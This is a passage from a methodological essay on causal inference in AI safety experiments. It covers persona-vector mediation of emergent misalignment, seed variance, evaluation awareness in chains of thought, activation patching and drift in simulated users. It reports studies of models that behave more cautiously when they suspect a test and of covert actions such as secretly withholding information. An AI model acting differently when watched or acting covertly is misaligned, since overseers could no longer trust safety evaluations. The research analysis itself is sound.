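Chen, Arditi and colleagues' steering experiments add evidence because they change the activations directly. Subtracting the vector while a model writes can suppress the trait, so the direction can influence behaviour, but this doesn't show that fine-tuning acted through it. Tang and colleagues, following the original method, subtracted the vector in the original model, which had not been fine-tuned, but testing for mediation requires intervening on the fine-tuned model.

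Blank and colleagues did this with the students trained on numbers. Let w be the direction in which training moved the student's activations, scaled to length 1. At one layer, they replaced the student's component along w with the original model's:

h₁ → h₁ + [(h₀ − h₁) · w] w

This undoes the change along w and leaves everything else in that layer alone, whereas deleting the whole component could push the activations to values that neither model normally has. Over half of the trait behaviour disappeared. Adding the same direction to the original model made the trait appear without training. Together, these results are good evidence that much of the effect passes through w, though a full mediation analysis requires further assumptions. However, w comes from the trained student itself, and a persona vector fixed in advance might capture less of the change.

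Two other studies also found that steering can change a model's rate of misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered four open-weight models with single features. This raised misalignment rates in aligned models to as much as 62% and returned misaligned models nearly to their original rates. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that steering along the average shift from training caused significantly more misalignment than along a random vector.

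*Persona Vectors* also describes preventative steering, in which researchers add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Since the vector already supplies the trait, training has less reason to build it into the network. If the trait depended entirely on the shift, and this blocked the shift, the trait should not appear. Tang and colleagues' results at their strongest setting are less tidy:

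| Training data | Model | Trait expression, strongest steering | Harmful requests that succeed, no steering | Harmful requests that succeed, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Llama 8B | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen 7B | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen 14B | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Hallucination | Llama 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Hallucination | Qwen 7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
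| Hallucination | Qwen 14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The trait became less common in every case but remained common in most. Either the steering did not fully block the shift, or the trait can also arise in other ways. Measuring S in these models would help distinguish these explanations. The hallucination vector also changed compliance with harmful requests far more than it changed hallucination. An intervention with such large side effects can't isolate one path from the data to the behaviour. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that stronger persona steering during training also raised scores on a question-answering test from 42.5% to 48.9%, an improvement the paper could not fully explain.

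### One fine-tuned model is one treated unit

Tang and colleagues trained one model for each setting, so each percentage in the table describes a single treated unit. Asking that model more questions makes its percentage more precise, but doesn't show what another copy would do after training on the same data with a different random seed, which sets things like the order of the examples.

Fine-tuning results can depend heavily on the random seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five copies of each model with the same data and settings but different seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared models trained on insecure and on secure code, using two seeds for each of 11 starting models. Only two showed emergent misalignment with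 both seeds, and three showed it with just one. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model trained on insecure code scored worse than the one trained on secure code with the first seed (p = 0.057) and better with the second (p = 0.038). These p-values can't reflect variation between seeds because each comes from a single seed.

Trained models correspond to prompts in the refusal experiment, and their answers correspond to runs. More answers from each model reduce only the sampling noise, so averaging out the differences between seeds requires more trained models.

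*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) collected 1,344 answers from each of three fine-tuned models. The model trained on medical data was misaligned in 26.8% of answers and the one trained on financial data in 34.5%. If the answers are treated as independent, this gap of 7.7 points is more than four standard errors. But if models trained on the same data differ with a standard deviation of 5 points, the gap between two single models has a standard error of over 7 points, and a gap of 7.7 is unremarkable. The two models certainly differ, but the difference could come from the variation between models trained on the same data rather than from the datasets.

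A standard deviation of five points across seeds is plausible. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of training a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, found that seeds changed accuracy more than any change to the data or training recipe did. It estimates that detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds in each arm, and that detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. Assuming the usual 80% power, these estimates imply a standard deviation of around 5 points. How much seeds matter depends on the outcome. All three seeds produced models that reasoned entirely in Greek, but the share of responses without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. Researchers therefore need a pilot with several seeds for the outcome they care about.

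Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each filtered dataset, combining four initialisations with three data orders, so the differences they found between filters are more reliable than most. Xiao and Aranguri calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the test prompts, so the intervals don't include the variation between retrainings.

Claims about datasets in general need many datasets as well as many seeds. For the correlation between P and the trait score, the sample size is the number of datasets. A correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.96 with 8 independent datasets, and from about 0.6 to 0.9 with 24. Versions of one dataset with different doses are not independent, and neither are several traits scored in the same model. The 426 test cases in *Alignment Forecasting* could come from as few as 27 trained models, because each model can supply 16 cases.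 They involve only five starting models, so the sample size for a claim about which kinds of model are more susceptible is five.

Training a model takes more compute than sampling answers from it, but researchers who train several models can often sample fewer answers in total. If the misalignment rate is 30% and the standard deviation between seeds is 5 points, one model with 1,344 independent answers gives a standard error of 5.2 points, while four models with 200 answers each (800 in total) give 3.0 points.

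## Evaluation awareness in the chain of thought: testing a mediator

Blank and colleagues tested whether training works through one direction in the model's activations by restoring the original model's activations along it. Researchers have tried a similar test on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Models tend to refuse harmful requests more often in runs where their chain of thought mentions that they may be being tested. If the remark causes those refusals, safety tests overstate how cautious the model will be with real users, but they may not if a third factor, such as an obviously dangerous prompt, causes both the remark and the refusals.

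The answer affects how much weight to put on a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often generated statements that it was being evaluated.

### Direct and indirect effects

In the refusal experiment, the developer adds a notice about outside reviewers to the system prompt. Let T be 1 for runs with the notice, M be 1 if the model makes the remark and Y be 1 if it refuses. M(t) is the remark status a run would have under treatment t, and Y(t, m) is the outcome if the developer gave treatment t and also set the remark to m. The ordinary potential outcome Y(1) is then Y(1, M(1)). Three effects follow:

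- The natural direct effect, E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))], is what the notice would do if every run kept the remark status it would have had without the notice.
- The natural indirect effect, E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))], is what the notice does by changing the remark.
- The controlled direct effect, E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)], is what the notice would do if the developer fixed the remark at the same value m in every run.

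The natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, because Y(1, M(0)) cancels out. Here are some new invented numbers for the experiment:

| | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with the remark | 20% | 60% |
| Refusals among runs without the remark | 50% | 55% |
| Refusals among runs with the remark | 60% | 70% |
| **Refusals among all runs** | **52%** | **64%** |

The notice's total effect is 0.12. Suppose for now that the remark alone explains why refusal rates differ between runs with and without it in the same arm. If treated runs had made the remark only 20% of the time, their refusal rate would have been 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.58. The natural direct effect is therefore 0.58 − 0.52 = 0.06. The natural indirect effect, which passes through the remark, is 0.64 − 0.58 = 0.06, or half of the total.

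The controlled direct effect is 0.05 if no run contains the remark and 0.10 if every run does. It is more useful to a developer who plans to train the model not to make the remark and wants to know what effect the notice would still have.

The even split between direct and indirect effects depends on which runs are used to calculate the indirect effect. The calculation above uses treated runs, in which the remark raises refusals by 15 percentage points. In control runs, it raises them by only 10 points, so increasing the remark rate from 20% to 60% would add 0.04 to the refusal rate, leaving a direct effect of 0.08. The difference of 0.02 comes from the interaction between the notice and the remark, and an analyst can count it as part of either effect.

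### The same table without mediation

To read these effects off the table, an analyst needs the following to hold among runs with the same measured pre-treatment variables:

- Nothing else affects both the treatment and the outcome.
- Nothing else affects both the treatment and the mediator.
- Nothing else affects both the mediator and the outcome.
- The treatment doesn't change any variable that affects both the mediator and the outcome.

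Random assignment of the notice rules out common causes of the notice and anything else. It does nothing about common causes of the remark and the refusal, because nobody randomized the remark. Suppose that half of the prompts are plainly harmful and half are ambiguous, and that the remark has no effect on refusal at all:

| Prompts | Remark, control | Refusal, control | Remark, treatment | Refusal, treatment |
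|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 28% | 72% | 78% | 84% |
| Ambiguous | 12% | 32% | 42% | 44% |
| **All** | **20%** | **52%** | **60%** | **64%** |

The notice raises the refusal rate by 12 percentage points on both kinds of prompt, and within each kind, the model refuses equally often with and without the remark. Pooling the prompts gives the same refusal rates as in the previous table. In the control arm, for example, 70% of the runs with the remark come from plainly harmful prompts, so the refusal rate for runs with the remark is 0.7 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.32 = 0.60. The analyst would again report an indirect effect of 0.06, although the true effect is zero.

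Comparing repeated runs of the same prompt would expose the mistake here, but even those runs differ. A chain of thought that begins by listing the dangers of a request is more likely to lead to both a remark and a refusal than one that begins by planning the answer.

The last assumption can fail even if the analyst records everything. Suppose the notice makes the model reason for longer, which gives it more opportunities both to mention a test and to find a reason to refuse. Reasoning length then confounds the relationship between the remark and the refusal, but it is also a result of the notice. Leaving it out keeps the confounding, while controlling for it in an ordinary regression removes part of the effect under study. Some methods can still recover the controlled direct effect, but the natural effects generally need stronger assumptions.

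Natural effects also involve Y(1, M(0)), the outcome of a run that receives the notice but contains the remark only if it would have done so without the notice. No ordinary experiment produces this outcome, but with a model, the developer can approximate its average. If the remark appears in 20% of control runs for a prompt, the developer can edit the chain of thought in the treatment arm so that a random 20% of runs contain it. This works only if an edited remark has the same effect as a spontaneous one.

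The indirect effect also has a simple limit that doesn't require any of this. The treatment can change a run's outcome through the remark only if it changes whether the run contains the remark. If the treatment adds the remark to 2% of runs and removes it from none, the remark can't account for more than 2 percentage points of the total effect.

### How much a rare remark can inflate a safety score

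In 2026 Aranguri and Bloom published *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, a study by the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute. They ran open-weight models on about 19 safety benchmarks and used a language model to flag every chain of thought that explicitly mentioned the possibility of being tested. According to the summary in *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, about 3% to 6% of runs contained such a remark, and in those runs the models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often.

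Even if the whole difference were causal, its effect on an average score would be small. A remark that appears in 6% of runs and raises refusals in those runs by 18 points adds about 1.1 points to the overall refusal rate. One that appears in 3% of runs and raises refusals by 3 points adds less than 0.1 points. The effect could be much larger on prompts or in future models where the remark is more common.

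The difference also mixes the effect of the remark with differences between prompts, as in the second table. The OLMo study therefore compares runs of the same question, and repeats the comparison at successive points in an open model's training. The questions come from FORTRESS, a benchmark of harmful requests written in the style of jailbreaks. OLMo 3.1 had the same earlier training as OLMo 3, plus about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, during which its remarks on being tested roughly doubled. The refusal gap between runs with and without the remark also tended to grow, but it fluctuated a lot.

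That growth is hard to interpret because only questions that produce both kinds of run can enter the comparison, and training changes which questions those are. A larger gap later in training may therefore reflect a different set of questions. To compare the gap fairly, the researchers could keep only questions that produce both kinds of run at every checkpoint, though this would leave a smaller, more unusual set.

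### Adding and removing the remark

Researchers test the effect of the remark itself by editing the chain of thought and letting the model continue from there. They can insert a sentence such as "the user might be testing me" into a run that lacks one. Or they can take a run that contains such a sentence, cut one copy just before it and another just after it, and compare the continuations. Everything up to the edit is the same in both versions, so the prompt and the earlier reasoning can't confound the comparison.

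Aranguri and Bloom used such edits with the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 on FORTRESS, and concluded that the sentence itself shifts the model towards refusal. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) then published a broader study that found little effect. They tested eight open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5, on four benchmarks with 500 items each. The benchmarks covered harmful requests, scenarios in which misaligned behaviour would pay off, moral dilemmas and political opinions. They compared runs in three ways:

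- Without editing anything, they ran each prompt ten times and compared the majority answer of the runs that mentioned a test with that of the runs that didn't.
- They inserted a sentence about being evaluated, either at the start of the chain of thought or about a third of the way through. In a control version they inserted a sentence of self-reflection that had nothing to do with evaluation.
- They cut runs before the first mention of a test and resampled, up to 20 times, until the model finished reasoning without one. As a control, they resampled from just after the mention.

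The insertion experiment needs a control sentence because inserting any foreign sentence might disturb the model. Comparing the effects of two foreign sentences subtracts that disturbance.

Inserting the remark a third of the way through changed almost nothing. Pooled across models, the effect sizes were at most 0.06 on Cohen's ω, which measures the difference between two distributions. (If two answers are otherwise equally likely, 0.06 corresponds to a shift of 3 percentage points.) Removing the remark gave effect sizes of at most 0.12. Without editing, the largest difference was 3.7 percentage points, mostly on the harmful requests.

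Some of the exceptions are large. Inserting the remark at the start raised the share of noncommittal answers to the political questions by 11.3 points. GPT-OSS-120b moved 26.1 points towards left-leaning answers, while other models that responded to the remark became less committal, so some opposing effects offset each other in the pooled figures. Qwen3-32B accounted for most of the effect on harmful requests.

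Knecht and colleagues suggest that models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards, which would explain why the position of the insertion matters. They also point out that the causal evidence for an effect came from one model on one benchmark, which is a fair objection to a general claim about language models. But their safety benchmark used plain requests, which the models already answered safely most of the time. If 95% of answers are safe, the remark can make at most the other 5% safe. FORTRESS leaves more room for an effect because its prompts are written to persuade the model to comply. The two results for Kimi K2.5 could therefore both be right.

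The removal experiment has a flaw, but it strengthens the null result. Resampling until the remark disappears selects continuations by what the model wrote. Suppose the remark has no effect, and half of the continuations from a given point are wary and half businesslike. Wary ones contain the remark 90% of the time and end in refusal 80% of the time, while businesslike ones contain it 10% of the time and end in refusal 40% of the time. Continuations that start after the remark are an even mix of the two, so they end in refusal 60% of the time. Those without any remark are 90% businesslike, so they end in refusal only 44% of the time, which creates a false effect of 16 points. This kind of selection should have made the remark's effect look larger, but Knecht and colleagues found only small differences.

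The other option is to keep every continuation sampled from the point before the remark, including those in which the remark reappears. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, tried this on 44 FORTRESS prompts with Qwen3-32B. In 66% of the continuations, the model made the same kind of remark again, often in the next sentence. An effect of 12 points would then appear as a gap of about 4, because only a third of the continuations lack the remark. To recover the full effect, an analyst could divide the gap by 0.34, using the cut as an instrument for the remark as in the reasoning-length experiments. This would assume that a remark has the same effect wherever it appears, and the division would triple the standard error.

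Insertion also estimates the remark's effect on runs that had no remark, while removal estimates it on runs that had one. The removal estimate is more relevant to whether spontaneous remarks inflate a safety score, because inserting the remark on a prompt where the model would never suspect a test provides little evidence about that.

### Tests of ability and tests of restraint

A model that mentions a test may have different tests in mind. Zhuang and Aranguri distinguish remarks about capability ("the user is testing my ability to follow instructions") from remarks about safety ("the user is testing my boundaries"). They ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 FORTRESS prompts, which they had chosen because they drew many remarks:

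| Remark in the run | Runs | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17,889 | 34.7% |
| About capability | 2,863 | 42.6% |
| About safety | 3,008 | 79.8% |
| About both | 1,982 | 54.1% |
| Unspecified | 1,103 | 77.2% |

The claim in the paper's title, that capability remarks predict compliance, is true only in comparison with safety remarks. Runs with a capability remark refuse somewhat more often than runs with no remark. Runs with an unspecified remark refuse nearly as often as runs with a safety remark, which a simple division into capability and safety remarks doesn't explain.

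Part of the gap between safety remarks and no remark comes from differences between prompts. Giving every prompt the same weight reduces the gap from 45 points to 35, but the two groups still don't have exactly the same prompts.

To test for a causal effect, Zhuang and Aranguri took one run without a remark for each of 52 prompts, replaced a randomly chosen sentence with one of 11 prepared remarks, and sampled 50 continuations. Compared with the generic sentence "The user is testing me," the six safety remarks raised refusals by 1.4 to 12.9 points, and four of the five capability remarks lowered them by 2.3 to 10. One passage of the paper gives these figures as changes in compliance, which would reverse the direction of every effect, but the abstract and discussion support reading them as changes in refusals. An experiment with a second model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, showed similar trends.

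In the paper's sign test, 10 of 11 remarks moved in the predicted direction, giving a p-value of about 0.011. The test treats the remarks as independent, but all 11 share the same prompts, starting runs and comparison sentence. The consistency across wordings is still useful evidence, as is the direct comparison between a capability remark and a safety remark, which differ by 21.9 points.

The safety remark in that comparison was about "my ability to refuse", which suggests refusing as well as mentioning a test. Zhuang and Aranguri concede that this wording is an obvious nudge. Since every remark mentions a test, the experiment shows that the content of a remark matters, but not how the model would behave if it hadn't thought of a test. The result may help explain why Knecht and colleagues found so little, because they inserted the same few general sentences on every benchmark.

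Zhuang and Aranguri also steered the model with the vector from Hua and colleagues. Among runs with a remark, steering towards evaluation reduced the share of pure safety remarks from 43.9% to 19.4% and widened the compliance gap between capability and safety remarks from 32 to 46 points. They correctly call this an association, because steering also changes which runs contain a remark. For the same reason, the share of pure safety remarks could fall without their number falling. About a third of the unsteered runs contained a remark. If steering raised that to roughly three-quarters, the number of runs with a pure safety remark would hardly have changed.

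### Prompts and training as treatments

Most of these experiments estimate only the effect of the remark on the answer. A mediation analysis also needs a treatment that changes the remark, such as a sentence in the prompt. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests two such sentences on 35 open-weight models with 200 harmful requests. Telling models that a grader would assess their response lowered average compliance from 18.0% to 13.2%. Telling them instead that "this is a real situation" lowered it to 12.2%. A belief in being tested could explain the first result but is unlikely to explain both. The two sentences may make the request seem more serious.

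In another experiment, Nayan and colleagues described tasks to a small DeepSeek model as either real or hypothetical. With the hypothetical framing, signs of evaluation awareness in the model's reasoning rose from 1.7% to 3.9% of runs, while outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7%. If the hypothetical framing only added signs of awareness and never removed them, the added signs could account for at most about 2 of the 6 points by which refusals fell. Most of the drop must then have another cause, presumably that harm in a hypothetical case seems less serious.

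In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) study cases where a model's values bias its answers and the model does not tell the user. In one task, coding agents graded text labelled with the names of different language models, although a single model had written all of it. Claude Code scored text labelled as Claude's higher than text labelled as GPT-4o's. An explicit instruction to rate fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex.

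Such an instruction might work directly, because the agent follows it, or indirectly, because the agent suspects that someone is checking its fairness. Either explanation would fit a finding that the instruction both raised evaluation awareness and lowered the bias. A researcher could test the indirect route by removing any mention of a check from the agent's reasoning while keeping the instruction in the prompt.

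In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from the user (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). The rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often reasoned that they were being tested for alignment, so recognizing the tests might have mediated part of the improvement.

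In unedited runs, the scenarios might explain a correlation between reasoning about being tested and good behaviour, because an unrealistic scenario may both look like a test and offer little reason to deceive anyone. The researchers therefore also edited the chain of thought, as Donnelly and colleagues describe. According to Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo, removing evaluation awareness made covert actions more common, and inserting it made them less common. Compared with the correlation, this is much better evidence that awareness affects covert behaviour.

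It doesn't show how much of the fall from 13% to 0.4% passed through awareness, and the researchers say only that they can't rule out some contribution. For stated awareness to explain the whole fall, training would have to change whether the model mentions a test in at least 12.6% of runs. The researchers could estimate a controlled direct effect by removing all mentions of a test from both the original and the trained model's reasoning and measuring how much of the difference in covert actions remains.

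### Recognition that the model doesn't mention

All these edits change words, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Suppose that recognition raises refusals by 20 points and also makes the model more likely to mention the test, but that the mention itself has no effect on refusals. Refusals will then be more common in runs where the model mentions the test, yet inserting or deleting the mention will not change the refusal rate. A researcher could correctly conclude that the mention has no effect, but would be wrong to conclude the same about recognition. Knecht and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, since the models they tested often mentioned the test again after the researchers had deleted the first mention.

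The clearest evidence comes from models like those of Hua and colleagues, which write type hints when they believe they are being evaluated. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams resampled the reasoning of two such models until a detector found no mention of evaluation. One model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in test-like contexts than in deployment-like ones, and the other 65.3 points more often. With context as the treatment, these gaps estimate its controlled direct effect when mention of evaluation is fixed at "absent". The estimates may be somewhat biased because resampling selects among continuations, but selecting against mentions of evaluation would more likely shrink the gap than create one.

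How much evaluation awareness goes unmentioned depends on the conditions. *Measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval* finds that Hua and colleagues' models normally mention nearly all the awareness that their type hints reveal, but that much more goes unmentioned when they have to answer immediately without reasoning. Donnelly and colleagues' model added its section sign to 99.7% of its answers to a set of exam questions, but its reasoning mentioned a test question in only 17% of them. These results show that recognition can affect behaviour without being mentioned, but not how often this happens in models that weren't trained to signal it.

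Evidence about ordinary models is more indirect. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* says that Claude Mythos behaved as if it had recognized tests, but its chain of thought showed no trace of this. Heidari and colleagues measured test recognition in six open-weight models with a probe built from Hua and colleagues' contrasting prompts. At the best layer, the probe separated test prompts from real conversations moderately well in every model. But on 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, its score hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and in most models it was no higher than for a random direction.

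The low correlation is weak evidence that recognition and the remark are largely separate, because the design left little variation in either measure. All 1,000 prompts came from one benchmark, so they probably varied little in how much they resembled a test, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers received the lowest possible score for mentioning a test. When Heidari and colleagues steered four of the models towards evaluation along the probe's direction, mentions of a test increased, so recognition and the remark are connected.

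A model's remark that it is being tested may also strengthen the effect of recognising the test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that steering a specially trained model towards evaluation increased its test-specific behaviour without a proportional increase in such remarks, which suggests that recognition can change behaviour without being verbalized. Steering while suppressing the remarks indicated that making them reinforces the change. In that case, recognition would have both a direct effect and an indirect effect through the remark, and studies that edit only the text would capture only the indirect effect.

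It would help to measure more than whether the model says it is being evaluated. In *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, Aranguri proposes using the scores a model gives to possible next words, which can show that a remark was likely even if the model didn't make it. This would still miss recognition that the model has no tendency to put into words. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) intervenes on individual neurons and explicitly doesn't assume that suppressing the remark removes the underlying recognition.

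### Activation patching

Activation patching applies the logic of mediation to a model's internal components. A researcher runs the model on two versions of a prompt and copies the activations of one component, such as a layer, part of a layer or a single direction, from the first run into the second, which then continues. If C(t) is the component's activation under treatment t, copying C(1) into the control run produces Y(0, C(1)), and copying C(0) into the treated run produces Y(1, C(0)).

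These combinations make natural effects hard to estimate in trials with people, but here the researcher can produce them for each prompt. Processing a fixed text involves no sampling, so the researcher can record the component's activations under both treatments and set them directly, instead of assuming there are no confounders.

Suppose a score for refusal is −1 without the notice about reviewers and 2 with it, a total effect of 3. Copying one layer's activations at the tokens of the user's request from the treated run into the control run raises the score from −1 to 1, so the indirect effect through those activations is 2. Copying in the other direction lowers the score from 2 to 0.5, so the indirect effect is 1.5. The two estimates differ, as 0.04 and 0.06 did in the refusal experiment, because the effect of the activations depends on the rest of the model's state.

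Like inserted text, patching may put the model in a state that it never reaches by itself. The two prompts also have to line up by token position. If the notice adds 20 tokens, the same position holds different words in the two runs, so the control prompt needs a neutral sentence of equal length. Once the model starts writing its response, random sampling can make the two texts diverge.

Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026) describe steering in terms of mediation in *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*. They argue that no unmeasured variable can confound the relationship between a layer's activations and the output, because the network's parameters are fixed. This is reasonable for the layer's complete state, because everything from the prompt must pass through it. It is less convincing for a subset of the layer's dimensions, because the prompt also affects the output through the other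 dimensions. An intervention on the subset still has a well-defined effect, but a correlation between the subset and the behaviour could come from the rest of the layer.

Their method learns which dimensions to steer. On three of four behaviours, it keeps 97% to 100% of the full vector's effect while using 10% to 30% of the dimensions. This shows that a small set of dimensions is enough to change the behaviour, but not that the model normally produces the behaviour through them. Patching between natural prompts would test that better.

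Patching also can't establish what a component represents. A direction that mediates the effect of a testing notice may represent the test, the presence of an observer or the seriousness of the request. In *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a vector based on the contrast between fictional and real scenarios changed Kimi K2.5's awareness and harmfulness together. Another vector reduced harm whether it raised or lowered awareness, which is hard to explain if the vector affects behaviour only through awareness. The effects may also vary by model. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* steered several reasoning models towards and away from test awareness and found different effects on safety across them.

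Combining patching with text editing could separate the effect of recognizing a test from the effect of remarking on it. The researcher would give the model the same written reasoning in both arms, with no mention of a test, and patch only a direction associated with evaluation in the prompt's activations. If the probability of refusal changed, the remark couldn't be responsible, because the written reasoning would be identical. To check that the direction doesn't just track how harmful the request seems, the researcher could repeat the experiment with harmless tasks on which the model behaves differently in tests, such as tasks involving type hints.

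## Simulated users: attributes that shift with the treatment

Researchers sometimes have language models play people, usually to test a product or message before trying it on real users. A company with a new chatbot might give a second model a short profile, such as "a 30-year-old man", let it talk to the chatbot, and then ask it how helpful the chatbot was. The company can use the same profile in both arms of an experiment, so the two groups of simulated users seem perfectly matched.

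Simulated users who share a profile across treatment arms match only in the attributes that the profile includes. A real participant has a job, an education and a level of fitness before the trial starts. For a simulated user, the model has to generate any of these that the profile omits, and it might not do so until it has processed the treatment. An attribute that is a safe moderator in a trial with people can therefore be a post-treatment variable in a simulation of the same trial.

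### How the treatment changes the user

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, imagine testing two health-coaching agents on the same simulated 30-year-old man. One agent discusses exercise in technical terms and the other in general terms. To continue each conversation plausibly, the model simulating him may write as a serious athlete with the first agent and as someone who exercises less with the second. If the simulated user reports being happier with the second agent, that agent may be more helpful, or the model may have simulated a man who is easier to please. Lin and colleagues call this change in the simulated user "user drift".

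Drift occurs because the model reasonably infers a simulated user's attributes from the treatment. Models learn mostly from text about people who chose what to read, what to buy and whom to talk to. In such text, a technical conversation about athletic training is good evidence that the person is an athlete. It is no longer evidence when an experimenter assigns the conversation at random, but the model usually isn't told that the assignment was random.

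Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, measured the same problem in a simulated shop. They had GPT-4o mini play customers who saw one of 40 grocery products at a price between zero and twice the usual price. When the researchers set a higher price, the model also filled in a higher price for a competing product, a higher price at the customer's last purchase and a later expiry date, all of which should be unrelated to a randomly chosen price.

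The simulated demand was also wrong. Simulated purchases first rose with the price and then fell, while among 991 real people who answered similar questions, purchases fell as the price rose. Drift could explain this, because when the price is low, the model may treat competing products as cheap too. The mismatch doesn't prove that explanation, but together with the shifts in the other variables, it is a strong reason not to treat the simulation as an experiment.

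### The size of the bias in an invented example

Suppose a developer tests whether a medical chatbot should explain a diabetes diagnosis in technical or plain language. The profile includes the simulated patient's age and diagnosis but nothing about medical knowledge. After the explanation, the developer checks whether the patient has understood the treatment plan:

| | Plain explanation | Technical explanation |
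|---|---|---|
| Patients with medical knowledge who understand | 80% | 80% |
| Patients without medical knowledge who understand | 70% | 40% |
| Share of patients with medical knowledge | 40% | 80% |
| **All patients who understand** | **74%** | **72%** |

Technical language doesn't affect understanding among simulated patients with medical knowledge and lowers it by 30 points among the others. But it also leads the model to simulate more patients with medical knowledge, so overall understanding is only 2 points lower.

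Lin and colleagues give a formula for this bias. Write μ(a, b) for the average outcome if the users simulated in arm b received treatment a. The experiment observes μ(1,1) − μ(0,0), which changes the treatment and the users at the same time. The true effect is

τ = [μ(1,1) − μ(0,0)] − ½[μ(1,1) − μ(1,0)] − ½[μ(0,1) − μ(0,0)]

Each of the last two brackets holds the treatment fixed and changes only the users. In the example, μ(1,0) is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 40 = 56%, and μ(0,1) is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 70 = 78%. The true effect is therefore −2 − ½(16) − ½(4) = −12 points. Drift hides most of the harm here, but with other numbers it could exaggerate an effect or make one appear where none exists.

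The −12-point effect applies to an equal mixture of the two arms' simulated users, 60% of whom have medical knowledge. If only 20% of real patients have it, the effect on real patients would be −24 points, even if the model simulated each kind of patient perfectly.

### Detecting drift

The developer can't calculate the bias directly, because the experiment never produces μ(1,0) or μ(0,1). Lin and colleagues instead ask simulated users about attributes that the treatment could not change in a real person, such as race or citizenship. Epidemiologists call these negative control outcomes. If the answers differ between the arms, the model is simulating different people. The total variation distance measures this difference as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two arms' answer shares. For medical knowledge in the example, it would be 0.4.

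The study tested six models in three settings, using simulated users whose profiles included only age and sex. In the survey setting, users read a statement in favour of either stricter border security or immigrants, then said how high a priority reducing illegal immigration should be. In the other two settings, a recommendation agent praised or criticised a particular book or film, and users rated how likely they were to read or watch it. Most models simulated 100 users, each 30 times per arm. Gemini 3 Flash simulated 10 users, each 5 times per arm.

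Before any correction, the answers to the control questions differed substantially between the arms for most models. In the film setting, the two smallest and oldest models showed very little drift. Lin and colleagues attribute this to those models' weaker ability to infer a person from a conversation. If they are right, drift would get worse as models improve. However, in the survey setting the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, drifted the most, so the evidence is mixed.

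The distance is biased upward in small samples, as Lin and colleagues point out. If a simulated user answers a yes-or-no question at random in both arms, a rough calculation gives an expected distance of about 0.10 with 30 runs per arm and 0.25 with 5. Averaging over more users doesn't remove the bias, because distances can't be negative. A fair baseline would be the distance between two batches of runs from the same arm.

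Five of the nine control questions in the survey setting ask about other policies, such as climate change and terrorism. A statement about border security might change a real person's answers to some of these, so a difference between the arms isn't necessarily drift. Questions about race and citizenship are safer but less sensitive to drift. In the book setting, demographic answers sometimes hardly differed between the arms while the estimated effect of the agent was still changing.

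### Adding attributes to the profile

Lin and colleagues address this by specifying more of each simulated user's attributes in advance. After the treatment, they ask each simulated user in both arms about another attribute, such as religion. They pool the answers from the two arms, draw one at random, add it to that user's profile in both arms, and start new conversations. They repeat this, two attributes at a time, until the control answers differ little between the arms. An attribute measured after treatment in one round becomes pre-treatment in the next, because both arms start with the same value.

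They added up to 26 attributes in this way. In the survey setting, adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased drift for several models. Drift fell once the profiles included religion and answers to questions chosen for their relevance to the topic. Results in the book and film settings were less consistent, and adding attributes did little to reduce drift for GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated treatment effects changed over the first few rounds and then levelled off.

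Levelling off doesn't show that the bias is gone, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. Some attributes always remain unstated, and including an attribute in a prompt isn't the same as conditioning on it statistically. Each addition may also narrow the range of people the model simulates. Long profiles cost more to run, and models become less able to recall them accurately. After the conversations about books, some models could no longer correctly report much of their own profile.

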